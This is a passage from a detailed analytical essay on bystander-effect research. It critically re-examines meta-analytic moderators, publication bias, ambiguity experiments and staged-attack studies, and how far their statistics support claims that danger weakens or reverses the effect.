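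The researchers compared dangerous with non-dangerous situations and used clarity afterwards to explain the difference. The abstract does not name ambiguity as a moderator. Urschler cites the meta-analysis for the claim that the effect occurs especially in ambiguous situations, but the dissertation's only evidence that it disappears in clear ones is a 1972 experiment by Clark and Word.

The distinction matters because danger and clarity don't always occur together. A colleague who falls off a ladder and screams is clearly in an emergency, but helping is not dangerous. A faint smell of gas is dangerous but unclear. If clarity weakens the bystander effect, the effect should be weak after the fall and strong with the gas. If danger weakens it because helpers need physical support, the pattern should be reversed, or the effect should perhaps be strong in both cases, since physical support doesn't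 help against a gas leak. A comparison that only sorts studies into dangerous and non-dangerous cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Fischer and colleagues claim only that the pattern is "consistent with" the model. Urschler notes that evidence on the underlying psychological process was lacking. Andreas Kastenmüller and Joachim Krueger, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, took part in a project funded by the DFG, the German research foundation. The project proposed seven experiments, partly to find out which psychological processes are at work in dangerous emergencies, so the question was evidently still open.

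### Conditions that come in bundles

The experimenters in the 105 studies often combined several features in one emergency. A staged assault, for example, has a perpetrator, is dangerous, and could physically harm anyone who intervenes. The first three rows of the table of moderators are therefore likely to describe many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate findings would be.

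Dangerous emergencies may also differ from safe ones in ways unrelated to danger. Suppose that danger makes no difference, and that the bystander effect is −0.2 in every field study and −0.5 in every laboratory study. If 70 percent of the dangerous emergencies but only 20 percent of the safe ones took place in the field, the average effect would be −0.29 for dangerous emergencies and −0.44 for safe ones, and danger would seem to weaken the effect by a third.

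The date of the studies is probably bundled with the danger to the helper. Most of the emergencies in the 1981 review were harmless to the helper, while the experiments with a violent attacker that Urschler describes date from 1976, 1985 and 2006, all after the 1975 dividing line. So the effect may have weakened over time because researchers began to stage attacks, or it may look weaker in attacks partly because those studies were done when studies in general were finding smaller effects.

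The usual way to separate several moderators is to put them into one regression and estimate each one's effect with the others held fixed. With only 105 studies, this method is limited. Eight yes-or-no features make 256 possible combinations, more than twice the number of studies, so many combinations would have no study. Coding more features does not help. An experiment can isolate the effect of danger by changing it and holding everything else constant, as Fischer and other colleagues did in 2006 by varying the build of a harasser.

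### One true effect or many?

The moderators that Fischer and colleagues report are evidence that the effect varies across studies, whereas their fixed-effect model assumes a single true effect. Their estimate of −0.35 is still meaningful as a weighted average of these studies, but it is a poorer guide to what would happen in a new situation.

How much difference this makes depends on how widely the true effects vary, which the abstract does not report. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2018) surveyed 200 meta-analyses in psychology and found that, in the median case, 74 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between studies and the rest was sampling error. The typical study had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect it was testing for, compared with the roughly 30 percent chance an average-sized bystander study would have.

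If the bystander studies vary as much as that median, real differences make up 74 percent of the variation. A study of 73 people has a standard error of about 0.24, so the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average would run from about −0.40 to −0.30 under the fixed-effect model and, assuming the same average, from about −0.44 to −0.26 under a random-effects model. Both intervals are below zero, so the conclusion that people help less on average when others are present is quite safe.

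If the true effects follow a normal curve with an average of −0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.4, people would be more likely to help in company than alone in about a fifth of situations. The 0.4 is borrowed from psychology at large. Still, a solid average bystander effect can exist alongside a good number of genuine reversals, and the average alone can't be used to identify the situations where the effect reverses.

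The moderator results are more vulnerable than the average effect to the limits of a fixed-effect test, which allows only for sampling error. Suppose 30 of the studies involved dangerous situations and 75 did not, and the average effects in the two groups differed by 0.15. The difference would be highly significant in a fixed-effect test (p = .003), but not in a test that also allowed for a standard deviation of 0.4 among the true effects (p = .13). With that much variation, a feature that made no difference would still appear significant in a fixed-effect test about one time in three. If none of eight features mattered, we would expect two or three false positives.

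It is unclear whether Fischer and colleagues used a fixed-effect model to test their moderators, since the abstract mentions that model only for the overall average. If they did, findings without independent support, such as the one about all-male groups, are the least secure. Separate experiments support the finding about danger.

### Unpublished studies

Some studies in which the presence of others made no difference may never have been published, and Fischer and colleagues' abstract mentions no check for this. Evidence from other meta-analyses is mildly reassuring. *Publication bias examined in meta-analyses from psychology and medicine* (2019) analyzed sets of similar studies within published meta-analyses, including some from *Psychological Bulletin*, which published the 2011 paper. It found weak evidence of mild publication bias.

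Shrinking the average effect from −0.35 to −0.2 would take about 80 unpublished studies of average size that found no effect, and shrinking it to −0.1 would take more than 260. Fewer would be needed if the unpublished studies had found reversals. Published effects could also be too large even if no studies were missing, because researchers who measured helping in several ways may have reported only the measure that showed an effect.

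A rough check for selective publication would be to count the significant results. If the true effect were −0.35 everywhere, about 30 of the 105 should be significant, or perhaps 45 if the true effects varied as much as in the example above. A much higher count would suggest selective publication. Nobody seems to have published a re-analysis that makes this count or averages the 105 effect sizes with a random-effects model.

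Publication bias may also have affected studies of dangerous emergencies differently. By the 1980s, an experiment in which people helped more in company was more surprising than another demonstration of the ordinary effect. If editors favoured surprising results, the published studies of dangerous emergencies would overstate how much danger weakens the effect. This is speculative, but it is a reason not to assume that publication bias could only have made the bystander effect look stronger.

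### The 2017 meta-analysis of helping and its situation

A larger meta-analysis, *To what degree do situational influences explain spontaneous helping behaviour?* (Lefevor, Fowers and colleagues, 2017), tested the broader claim, which some moral philosophers had drawn from the experiments, that situations entirely determine whether people help. It combined 286 effects from 46,705 participants. The experiments compared adults in a situation meant to encourage or discourage helping with a control group for whom the experimenters had changed nothing. The meta-analysis counted only actual, one-sided helping.

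The situations affected helping in the expected directions. But many people helped in the control groups and even in situations that discouraged helping, and helping was "far from universal" in situations that encouraged it. Lefevor and colleagues concluded that situational factors cannot explain all helping and that people may differ in how they respond to the same cues.

The team had expected something like this. Their 2012 grant proposal, *Making Psychological Research Safe for Research on Virtues* (Fowers, Lefevor and colleagues), described the aim as debunking the idea that situations determine ethical decisions. They planned for 400 to 600 studies. Their motive does not count against the result, which requires only that some people help in situations that discourage helping and some fail to help in situations that encourage it.

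One step in their argument is weaker. Helping in control groups does not show that something other than the situation is responsible, because a control group is in a situation too. A person who meets a stranger with a dropped bag on a quiet street has had no experimental treatment, but may stop in large part because the street is quiet. Differences in behavior among people in the same condition are better evidence, though some of those differences may come from things nobody recorded, such as who was in a hurry.

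The presence of others is only one of the many things varied in the experiments that the 2017 analysis covers, so the analysis does not estimate the bystander effect, and its results neither confirm nor contradict the −0.35. Other people do not always discourage helping. *Does observability affect prosociality?* (Bradley, Lawrence and Ferguson, 2018) combined 134 effects from 117 papers and found that people behave slightly more generously when somebody can observe them. The observer in such a study is usually just an audience, while a bystander in an emergency could also help.

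The average bystander effect is compatible with the point about individual differences. If 50 of every 100 people help when alone and 35 help when others are present, and the presence of others never makes anyone more willing to help, then 35 people help in both cases, 50 help in neither, and the other 15 help only when alone.

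## Does the effect depend on an unclear situation?

Fischer and colleagues did not list ambiguity among their moderators in 2011. The evidence that the bystander effect depends on an unclear situation comes from individual experiments, mostly from the 1970s, in which researchers staged a clearer and a less clear version of the same accident. Researchers can show fairly easily that people help more when an event is plainly an emergency, even by testing every participant alone. To learn whether clarity also narrows the gap in helping between people alone and people in groups, they have to stage both versions for each condition.

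### The maintenance man's fall

Russell Clark and Larry Word published the best-known test in 1972. Participants sat in a room alone, in pairs or in groups of five, and heard a maintenance man fall in the next room. In one version he cried out in pain. In the other, according to Wolfson's literature review in *Individual and situational determinants of altruism and helping behaviour* (1978), participants heard the same fall without any words referring to an injury.

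| People in the room | Sessions with help, cries of pain | Sessions with help, no cries | Expected without cries if members acted independently | Each person's chance of helping, no cries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 100% | 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 100% | 40% | 83% | 10% |

The expected rates apply the formula for independent bystanders to the 30 percent of lone participants who helped. The last column solves the same formula for P_I, in the form that Stalder takes from the 1981 review:

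P_I = 1 − (1 − P_G)^(1/N)

This is 1 minus the square root of 0.8 for pairs and 1 minus the fifth root of 0.6 for groups of five.

The man who fell silently got help slightly more often when five people were in the next room (40 percent) than when one was (30 percent). But each of the five had only about a 10 percent chance of helping, a third of the rate for a person alone. Each member of a pair was about as unlikely to help as each of the five. The drop from 30 to 10 percent is a g of about −0.7, twice the average in the 2011 meta-analysis.

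The 1972 experiment is usually cited for what happened in the clear version, but the −0.7 is not secure evidence of a strong effect in the unclear version either. All the percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten sessions for each group size. If so, three helpers out of ten lone participants are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11 to about 60 percent. If the true rate was 11 percent and group members acted independently, someone would help in 21 percent of pairs and 44 percent of five-person groups. That is almost exactly what Clark and Word observed, so there would have been no bystander effect. Also assuming ten sessions for each group size, a test of whether people alone and people in groups had the same chance of helping gives a p of about .12.

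The evidence for a difference between the two versions is much stronger. Without the cries, helping among people who were alone fell from 100 percent to 30 percent. With ten people in each version, chance would produce a gap that large about three times in a thousand. Since these participants had no companions, ambiguity reduces helping by itself, and any effect of pluralistic ignorance would be in addition to that.

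### What a rate of 100 percent can hide

Urschler cites the 1972 experiment as evidence that the bystander effect disappears when an emergency is clear. But everyone who heard the accident alone helped, so a ceiling effect may have hidden the influence of other bystanders. The accident may have been compelling enough that people in groups helped even if being with others made them considerably less willing.

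The ceiling is a particular problem for groups, because the 100 percent figure is the share of sessions in which at least one person helped. If each member of a five-person group had only a 50 percent chance of helping, half the rate of a person alone, someone would still help in 97 percent of sessions, and all ten sessions would end in help about 73 percent of the time. The ceiling can also hide a smaller drop in pairs. If each member's chance fell to 80 percent, all ten pairs would still produce a helper about two times in three.

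The same weakness appears when one converts the result of the clear version to a g. Everyone helped, so the odds of helping are infinite and the conversion breaks down. Analysts usually fix this by adding half a case to every count. For ten people alone and ten pairs, this gives a g of 0 with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −2.2 to +2.2. That interval includes the −1.3 from the seizure experiment, so a g of 0 here is not evidence that the effect was absent.

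Response times are less subject to the ceiling, and groups were still slightly slower than people alone. Clark and Word discussed distance from the door as a reason, since people who sit farther away take longer to get through it, however quickly they decide. Distance may well account for a small difference, but it would also have to offset the advantage groups get from being timed by their quickest member, who should usually beat a person alone. If decision times followed an exponential distribution (many short times and a few long ones), the first of five independent people would decide, on average, in a fifth of the time one person takes. A group only as fast as a lone person would then consist of people who are individually much slower. This argument is much weaker if everyone jumped up at once, since nearly all of the remaining time would be walking.

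Clark and Word also had to explain why their results differed from those of a similar experiment in New York. Latané and Judith Rodin had staged an accident there in the late 1960s in which a woman fell and cried out in pain, and Wolfson reports that people alone were significantly more likely to respond than people in groups. The unclear version of Clark and Word's experiment counts against the explanation that people in Florida, where they ran it, were simply more willing to help a stranger. When the man didn't cry out, 70 percent of lone participants left him where he was.

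This answer rules out a Florida population that helps in all circumstances, but it does not establish that New Yorkers would also have reached 100 percent. *Will This Help Be Helpful?* found that people in the United States and Japan differed in helping strangers especially when it was ambiguous whether the stranger needed help. One of its studies varied the likelihood that the stranger was pregnant or sick. If New York and Florida differed in the same way, a scream from the next room would be a poor way to detect it, since everybody tends to help when the need is clear.

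### Clearly hurt, or clearly asking for help?

In Clark and Word's experiment, the man's cries of pain made the accident clearer, but they also made him sound more badly hurt than a man who fell and went quiet. Participants may have helped because the accident seemed more serious, and the design cannot separate the effect of seriousness from the effect of clarity.

An experiment that Yakimovich and Saltz reported in *Helping behavior* (1971) comes closer to doing so. Each of 33 male students at Wayne State University in Detroit filled in a questionnaire about values, alone in a second-floor room with an open window. Below, an actor dressed as a workman was washing the first-floor windows. He knocked over his ladder and pail, screamed, and lay on the pavement clutching his ankle. In one version he went on moaning and cursing softly. In the other he also cried for help now and then, without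 looking up or giving any sign that he knew somebody was watching.

Every student jumped up and went to the window. Beyond that, Yakimovich and Saltz counted almost any response as help, including calling down to ask whether the man was all right or fetching the experimenter from the next room. Of the 16 students who heard him cry for help, 13 (81 percent) helped, compared with 5 of the 17 (29 percent) who heard only moans. The other 12 who heard only moans stared out of the window and went back to the questionnaire. The difference of 52 points has a margin of error of about 29 points either way, so it is large, but its exact size is uncertain.

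Yakimovich and Saltz had expected the cry to work by making the accident seem worse. To check, they showed both versions to eight graduate students and asked in which one the man seemed in greater pain and distress. Three chose the version without the cry, and five saw no difference. Several volunteered that they would have helped in the version with the cry because the man had called for help.

Seriousness therefore probably does not explain the result, at least in this experiment. But there were only eight judges, and Yakimovich and Saltz did not ask the participants how badly hurt they thought the man was. They asked only one non-helper for his reasons, and he said he had not wanted to "get involved".

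Bystanders can also be sure that something is wrong but unsure whether it calls for a stranger's help. Wolfson cites the experiment as evidence that ambiguity reduces helping, but if an ambiguous event is one that people can read as harmless, the moaning workman's fall was barely ambiguous. The students had heard a scream and could see a man on the ground holding his ankle. They could not tell whether he wanted anything from them, and the cry made that clear.

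Yakimovich and Saltz tested everyone alone, so their experiment cannot show whether the cry would have made a companion's presence matter less. Each student also knew that the experimenter was next door and that other people were in the building, and may have left the workman to them. But the experimenter was just as close in both versions, so her being nearby cannot explain why the cry mattered.

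### Does company matter more when things are unclear?

According to Wolfson, Clark and Word found in 1974 that added ambiguity affected pairs more than people alone, a comparison that the ceiling had prevented two years earlier. If people in a group acted independently, ambiguity would reduce help less in groups than among people alone, because only one member has to see through it. In the 1972 figures, removing the cries lowered the rate of help from people alone by 70 points. The rate would have fallen by 49 points for independent pairs and 17 for independent groups of five, but it fell by 80 and 60 in the real groups.

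According to Wolfson's summary, the 1974 result occurred because ambiguity makes people afraid of acting inappropriately only when somebody else is there. This fear, called evaluation apprehension, would explain why ambiguity reduced helping more in pairs. It doesn't explain why ambiguity also reduced helping among people alone, most of whom did nothing in 1972 even though nobody could see them make a mistake.

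*Helping as a Function of Number of Bystanders and Ambiguity of Emergency* (Solomon, Solomon and Stone, 1978) reports the widest set of tests, with one field study and three laboratory studies. They compared emergencies that bystanders could see and hear with emergencies that they could only hear. When people could only hear the emergency, they helped less and the bystander effect was stronger.

This method has an advantage over adding cries, because a wall between the victim and the bystanders changes how much the bystanders know without changing how badly the victim is hurt. It also shows the pattern outside the laboratory. But seeing the victim does more than clarify the situation. Bystanders who can see the victim may feel that the victim can see them, which makes it harder to do nothing. People who watch an accident together also often see one another flinch.

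Whether bystanders can see one another flinch may matter a good deal. Wolfson describes a 1973 experiment in which Darley, Lewis and Teger found that groups of naive bystanders who could exchange reactions responded to an emergency as often as people alone did, while groups whose members could not see one another's reactions tended not to respond. Darley and his colleagues reasoned that people who flinch at a noise unintentionally show one another that something has happened. On this account, other people can make an unclear event clearer as well as obscure it.

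A confederate told to stay calm replaces this source of information with a misleading one. Wolfson reports that Ross and Braband tested this in 1973 by pairing participants with a blind confederate who did nothing. In one emergency, odourless smoke entered the room. The blind confederate could not have known about it, so his calm carried no information, and participants acted as often and as quickly as people who were alone. In the other, an injured workman screamed, which the blind confederate had obviously heard. Participants then responded less often than people who were alone and no more often than people with a sighted confederate.

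Ross and Braband's result with the scream is hard to reconcile with the view that clarity eliminates the bystander effect. The scream was much like the cries in Clark and Word's clear version, yet one passive companion was enough to reduce helping. The most likely reason for the difference is that Clark and Word's participants sat with real strangers, who were free to look alarmed, while Ross and Braband's sat with an actor.

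A 1969 experiment by Korte does not fit the idea that people judge an event by how others react to it. Participants heard an apparent asthma attack, and some also heard comments from other supposed listeners. Wolfson reports that it made no difference whether the comments were excited or casual. Participants who heard no comments helped significantly more than either group, perhaps because they had no reason to think anyone else knew about the attack.

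Some evidence suggests that the number of people present can change how serious an event looks. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* describes a study that used written scenarios set among passengers, in which people judged the milder violence less serious when more passengers were present. Written scenarios are poor evidence of what people would do, but a reasonable way to find out how people interpret an event.

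Wolfson also ran four laboratory experiments with a simulated fall from a ladder. She concluded that group size "may" matter more in ambiguous emergencies, when bystanders cannot communicate, and when the other bystanders are passive confederates. Her caution is sensible, because laboratory experiments tend to combine these features. The emergency is often a tape recording from another room, and the companions are often actors. Passers-by in a field experiment usually see both the event and everyone else's first reaction. Ambiguity could therefore be part of the reason the 2011 meta-analysis found a weaker effect in the field.

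### How strong is the case?

There is good evidence that ambiguity makes people less likely to help, even when they are alone. There is fair evidence that it also makes the bystander effect larger. Clark and Word's 1974 result and all four studies by Solomon and colleagues point the same way. But few studies have directly compared ambiguous and clear situations, and those are old. They also differed in whether the companions were actors, which affects the gap in helping between people alone and people in company.

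The evidence that clarity removes the effect is weak. It rests mainly on the 1972 experiment, where an effect of ordinary size would have been very hard to detect, and other results point the other way. The victim in the seizure experiment pleaded for help, yet the supposed presence of four other listeners still reduced helping, with a g of about −1.3. The e-mail asking for the library's web address was also explicit, and people replied less often when they saw many co-recipients than when they were the only recipient. That difference is a g of about −0.7, the same as in Clark and Word's unclear version.

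The bystanders in both of those experiments could not see or hear one another, so the likely cause is diffusion of responsibility, which does not require an unclear event. A clear emergency may therefore remove most of the effect when bystanders can watch one another react, but much less of it when they only know that there are other bystanders.

It would take a large experiment to establish how much clarity weakens the bystander effect. Suppose that 80 percent of people alone help in the clear version and 40 percent in the unclear one, which keeps both rates away from the ceiling, and that clarity halves the effect, from −0.7 to −0.35. A researcher would need more than 400 people in each of the four conditions, or over 1,700 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change. Clark and Word had about 160 participants across both versions in 1972, if they ran ten sessions for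 each group size.

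## Does a dangerous attacker remove or reverse the effect?

An attack in progress is usually hard to mistake for something harmless, but anyone who steps in may get hurt. Experimenters have rarely staged attacks. In *Social relations and presence of others affect bystander intervention*, Liebst, Philpot and colleagues attribute this to the practical and ethical difficulty of exposing participants to danger. Urschler cites four such experiments, from 1976, 1985, 2006 and 2013, as evidence that danger weakens or reverses the bystander effect.

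When the attacker is dangerous, a study may find that the bystander effect is smaller, undetected or reversed. To show that danger makes the effect smaller, researchers need four conditions, because they have to compare the gap in helping between people alone and people in company for a dangerous attacker and a less dangerous one. The effect is undetected if the gap with a dangerous attacker is too small to distinguish from chance. An effect can be both smaller and undetected, and neither finding implies a reversal.

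### A slight attacker and a fierce one

The 2006 experiment by Fischer and colleagues is the only one of the four that clearly reports all the rates needed for these comparisons. *The bystander phenomenon revisited* (Jarrett, 2005) describes the set-up. The experimenters told 86 participants that they would be observing how men and women flirt. The participants then watched recordings that they believed were a live video feed of pairs of strangers meeting in the next room. Two meetings passed without incident. In the third, played by professional actors, the man grew steadily more aggressive until he was abusive and violent towards the woman.

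Some participants saw a huge, fierce-looking man in the third clip, and others saw a skinny one. Half watched alone, and the other half sat beside a confederate. When the man became aggressive, the confederate shrugged and said that he or she did not want to get involved.

| Attacker | Helped when alone | Helped beside the confederate | Difference | g (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
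| Slight | 50% (12 of 24) | 5.9% (1 of 17) | −44 points | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) |
| Fierce | 44% (11 of 25) | 40% (8 of 20) | −4 points | −0.1 (−0.7 to +0.6) |

The percentages are published, but the counts are reconstructed. The 5.9 percent rate is one person in 17. If the analysis included all 86 participants, groups of 24, 17, 25 and 20 match the four percentages exactly and are closer to equal in size than any other exact match. Splits that match the percentages after rounding, such as 22, 17, 27 and 20, give almost the same statistical results.

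With the slight attacker, the bystander effect was very large, about four times the average in the 2011 meta-analysis, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = .005). With the fierce attacker, it nearly disappeared, almost entirely because people who had company helped more often. Their rate of helping rose from 6 to 40 percent, while the rate among people alone fell from 50 to 44 percent, a difference easily explained by chance. So there is no sign in this experiment that danger makes people more helpful in general.

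The bystander effect was probably smaller with the fierce attacker, but the evidence is thin. Directly comparing the gap in helping between people alone and people in company for the two attackers gives a p of about .04. That result depends heavily on the single helper among the 17 people who watched the slight attacker in company. If two of them had helped, p would have been about .08. One helper in 17 is compatible with a true rate of up to 29 percent. If the true rate was near the top of that range, the ordinary bystander effect in this set-up was much smaller than it looks, and danger had less of it to remove.

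### Why a gap of four points doesn't show absence

In their abstract, Fischer and colleagues describe people facing the fierce attacker alone and in company as "similarly likely" to help, which is a fair description of 44 and 40 percent. Jarrett writes that the effect "virtually disappeared", which is true of the sample but leaves open what happens among people in general.

With 25 people in one group and 20 in the other, the four-point difference has a margin of error of about 29 percentage points, so the presence of others may have lowered helping by as much as 33 points or raised it by as much as 25. Converted to g, the interval includes both the average effect of −0.35 and a moderate reversal.

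Suppose the bystander effect were its ordinary size (g = −0.35) even with the fierce attacker, so that 44 percent of people would help alone and 29 percent in company. An experiment with groups this small would produce a statistically significant difference only about one time in six. The other five times, researchers might conclude that danger had removed the effect.

Fischer and colleagues had predicted that the usual bystander effect would not occur in dangerous situations, partly because people will risk more to help when not helping would have worse consequences. Their small sample made this prediction easier to confirm, because a study with few participants is less likely to detect a difference. To show that the presence of others changes the rate of helping by less than 10 percentage points in either direction, they would have needed about 190 people in each of the two fierce-attacker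 groups, even if the two observed rates had been identical.

### Other limits of the 2006 experiment

The confederate stayed calm and also said that they didn't want to get involved, which set an example of refusing. This may partly explain why only one person in 17 helped against the slight attacker. It also makes the 40 percent who helped against the fierce attacker more striking, because they had just heard that the other person would not join in. Their helping doesn't fit well with the idea that companions encourage people by offering physical support.

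The bigger attacker was a greater threat both to the woman and to anyone who intervened, and either danger could have changed how people behaved. He may also have made the event look more serious, although by the end of the clip there was little doubt that it was serious in either version.

The participants were 54 women and 32 men, according to innovations-report's *Bystanders become good samaritans when the stakes are high*. This left about eight men per condition, too few to test whether men and women reacted differently. Jarrett quotes Fischer as saying that people in real trouble have a good chance of getting help even when another bystander is present. In innovations-report, the same comment refers to "more than one bystander". The experiment never had more than one companion, so only Jarrett's version matches what it tested.

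The confederate never helped, so the experiment measured only the individual participant's chance of helping. We can roughly estimate the woman's chance of getting help from at least one of two real witnesses by assuming that they act independently. With the fierce attacker, two witnesses who each helped 40 percent of the time would give her a 64 percent chance, up from 44 percent with one witness. With the slight attacker, two witnesses who each helped 5.9 percent of the time would give her an 11 percent chance, down from 50 percent with one.

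### A staged attack in a car park

Harari, Harari and White (1985), in *The Reaction to Rape by American Male Bystanders*, ran the experiment that later writers most often describe as a reversal. They simulated an attempted rape outdoors, in front of men walking to their parked cars. According to Urschler, a woman walked ahead of the men until a man came out of the bushes and grabbed her, with one arm round her waist and a hand over her mouth. She gave muffled screams and finally yelled for help. The men saw this either alone or in groups of two or three.

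At the site, they could walk away, step in themselves, or fetch a police officer. Groups intervened more often than lone men, and nearly all who intervened did so directly.

Urschler and Liebst and colleagues both report this as people being more likely to intervene in company than alone. But Harari and colleagues wrote in their abstract that intervention was more frequent "by groups of bystanders than by individual bystanders", which may be a statement about groups. If they counted a group as intervening when any member did, the result measures the victim's chance of being helped, and an ordinary bystander effect could have produced it. Even with an effect of average size, a victim can be more likely to get help from a pair or group of three than from a lone man, although each man in the group is less likely to act.

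To show a reversal, groups would have to intervene more often than they would if each man acted independently. If 50 percent of lone men intervened, at least one man would have to intervene in more than 75 percent of pairs and more than 87 percent of groups of three.

Men who walk to their cars together probably don't act independently, though. When one runs towards the attacker, his companion may well follow. Suppose again that 50 percent of lone men intervene, and that at least one man intervenes in 60 percent of pairs. If both men help in each of those pairs, the individual rate is 60 percent, which is a reversal. If only one man helps in each, the individual rate is 30 percent, which is a sizeable bystander effect.

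The result shows that the woman was more likely to get help when the witnesses came in groups, which is unusual for witnesses who can see one another. In the 1981 data on real groups, a second witness lowered the victim's chance of getting help.

Even so, the attacker is not the only possible reason. Urschler describes only one version of the scene, with no harmless event for comparison, so the experiment cannot show how the men would have behaved without danger. The experiment also combined nearly every feature that went with a weaker effect in the 2011 meta-analysis: the emergency was dangerous, a perpetrator was present, helping risked injury, all the bystanders were men, none of them was a confederate, the setting was the field, and the study came after 1975. The only remaining feature was that the bystanders knew one another, and the men in each group probably did.

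The men had presumably formed these groups themselves, since experimenters can't easily assign passers-by to walk with strangers. If so, the men in groups may have differed from the lone men in ways besides group size. For example, they may have been younger or on their way home from an evening out together.

### A bicycle thief

Fischer and Greitemeyer (2013), in *The Positive Bystander Effect*, staged a bicycle theft in a public place with no victim on the scene. The thief looked fierce in one condition and not in the other, and passers-by saw the theft with or without a passive bystander present. This is a useful change from the 2006 experiment, because a fierce thief is more dangerous to whoever confronts him, but the owner loses a bicycle either way.

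The article's title and subtitle describe a reversal, in which passive bystanders increase helping when the helper has more to fear. The abstract instead compares responses to two thieves. With a bystander present, people intervened more often against the fierce-looking thief than against the other thief. Without a bystander, the thief's appearance made no such difference.

The findings reported in the abstract are not enough to show a reversal, which would require people facing the fierce thief to intervene more often with others present than alone. The 2006 results also fit the abstract's description, yet people facing the fierce attacker were still slightly less likely to help when others were present.

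Urschler describes the bicycle experiment in both ways. One passage repeats the comparison between the two thieves. Another states that other bystanders raised intervention when the consequences were serious, which would be a reversal. Since Fischer supervised the dissertation, the stronger statement may well reflect the full data. But without the rates for the fierce thief, the size and margin of error of the claimed reversal are unknown. If the experiment resembled the others, the margin was wide.

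The thief's appearance may also have changed how passers-by interpreted the event. A mild-looking man struggling with a bicycle lock could be an owner who has lost his key. Passers-by may have more readily believed that a fierce-looking man was stealing the bicycle. If so, pluralistic ignorance would be less likely with the fierce thief, and the result would depend on how clear the theft was at least as much as on the danger.

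### A fight heard over an intercom

The oldest of the four experiments is Shalom Schwartz and Avi Gottlieb's *Bystander reactions to a violent theft* (1976). Urschler describes it as a reversal in which people were more likely to intervene with others present than alone, but the original abstract reports that they were more likely to intervene alone.

Schwartz and Gottlieb had 72 male Israeli students take part in what seemed to be a discussion over an intercom. During it, each student heard an intruder start a quarrel with another participant, followed by the sounds of a physical fight. In one condition, the student believed that he was the only person who could hear it. In the other four, he believed that others could hear it too, and the experimenters varied whether he knew that the others were failing to react and whether the others were aware of what he did. The five conditions averaged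 about 14 students each.

Students helped less when other listeners were present, which the researchers attributed to diffusion of responsibility. They were slower to help when they knew the others were doing nothing. A student who knew that the others were aware of his actions was more likely to help. Evaluation apprehension, usually given as a reason why people do nothing in front of others, here increased helping.

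That finding may be the source of the mistaken description. Students whose actions others could observe helped more than students whose actions others could not, but both groups were with other people, so this difference is not a reversal. The two influences may have roughly cancelled out for the observed students, so that they helped about as often as the lone students. They may even have helped more often in one of the four conditions, but the researchers did not report this in their abstract. They reported an ordinary bystander effect with a violent attacker.

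With 14 people in each condition, the difference between two conditions would have to be at least about 40 points to be statistically significant. If the researchers detected diffusion of responsibility by comparing two such groups, the effect in their sample must have been large. It probably overstates the true effect, as significant differences in small studies usually do.

Schwartz and Gottlieb (1980), in *Bystander anonymity and reactions to emergencies*, followed this up in two experiments with 179 students, one using a violent assault and the other a seizure. Students who were anonymous to the other bystander had less reason to worry about that person's opinion, and this changed how much they helped. Being anonymous to the victim made no difference. Schwartz and Gottlieb concluded that evaluation apprehension can either increase or reduce helping, depending on what people think the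 other bystanders expect of them. The experiments varied what the other bystander knew, and their main design had no condition with the student as the only witness. They are evidence about how other bystanders influence people, but they can't show whether the bystander effect shrinks or reverses in an assault.

### How many of these are reversals?

The table sorts the four experiments by the comparison that their researchers reported.

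| Experiment | Reported comparison | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Schwartz and Gottlieb's *Bystander reactions to a violent theft* | Less help in company than alone | Ordinary bystander effect |
| Harari and colleagues | Groups intervened more often than lone men | Better for the victim; unclear for the individual |
| Fischer and colleagues, 2006 | 44% alone and 40% in company with the fierce attacker; 50% and 5.9% with the slight one | Smaller, then undetected |
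| Fischer and Greitemeyer | In company, more help against a fierce thief than a mild one | Probably smaller; a reversal claimed |

None of the four reported comparisons establishes that people are more likely to help against a dangerous attacker when others are present than when they are alone. The car park and bicycle thief experiments may have found this. Even if both did, that would be two reversals in about four decades of staged attacks, and the men in one of those experiments probably knew one another.

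There is better evidence that danger makes the effect smaller. The 2006 experiment supports this directly but narrowly, and the bicycle experiment probably does too. The 2011 meta-analysis by Fischer and colleagues found a weaker effect in dangerous situations and when a perpetrator was present. However, it covered studies up to 2010, probably including the 2006 experiment, so the two are not independent evidence. The bicycle experiment came later and adds new evidence, but Fischer and Greitemeyer worked on all three studies. A replication by researchers with no stake in the idea would add more than another study from the same group.

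The 1976 experiment counts against the stronger claim that danger removes the effect altogether. However, its students could not see how the other listeners were reacting, whereas the participants in the 2006 experiment sat next to their companion and had heard him or her refuse to act. This difference may matter because only the 1976 students could leave it to others to help the victim.

An experiment large enough to settle the question would be difficult to stage. If 44 percent of people help against a fierce attacker when alone and 60 percent help when others are present, researchers would need about 150 participants in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. The 2006 experiment had about 45 across both conditions. Liebst and colleagues instead studied surveillance footage of 81 real assaults. They expected a reversal but found an ordinary bystander effect.

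## Why would the effect weaken or reverse?

Psychologists have offered four main reasons why the presence of others might hold people back less in some emergencies. Danger may make an emergency so clear and distressing that people act regardless of who else is there. Other bystanders may be useful allies against an attacker. Some emergencies require several helpers, so a witness cannot leave the job to somebody else. And people who feel that others are watching them may help in order to protect their reputation.

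Only some of these explanations readily account for a reversal. A lone witness can see a clear and distressing attack just as well as a witness in a group, so clarity and distress can close the gap between P_A and P_I but have no obvious way to push P_I above P_A. Allies, fellow helpers and an audience are present only in groups, and any of them could in principle make people more likely to help in a group than alone.

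### Distress and the cost of doing nothing

According to Piliavin and colleagues' 1981 arousal-cost-reward model, a person who sees somebody in distress becomes aroused. If the person attributes the arousal to the victim's plight, it is unpleasant, and helping is an effective way to end it. Whether the person helps depends on the costs. In Urschler's summary, the costs of helping can include effort, time, injury, disgust or other people's disapproval, while the costs of doing nothing can include guilt, blame, continued distress and harm to the victim.

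People usually feel less bad about doing nothing when others are present, for instance because they feel less responsible, as van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues (2012) explain in *Be aware to care*. Fischer's group argues that danger makes doing nothing feel worse again, because witnesses recognise a dangerous emergency faster and with less doubt, and the victim stands to lose more. The witnesses' distress then grows until they help, whether or not others are present.

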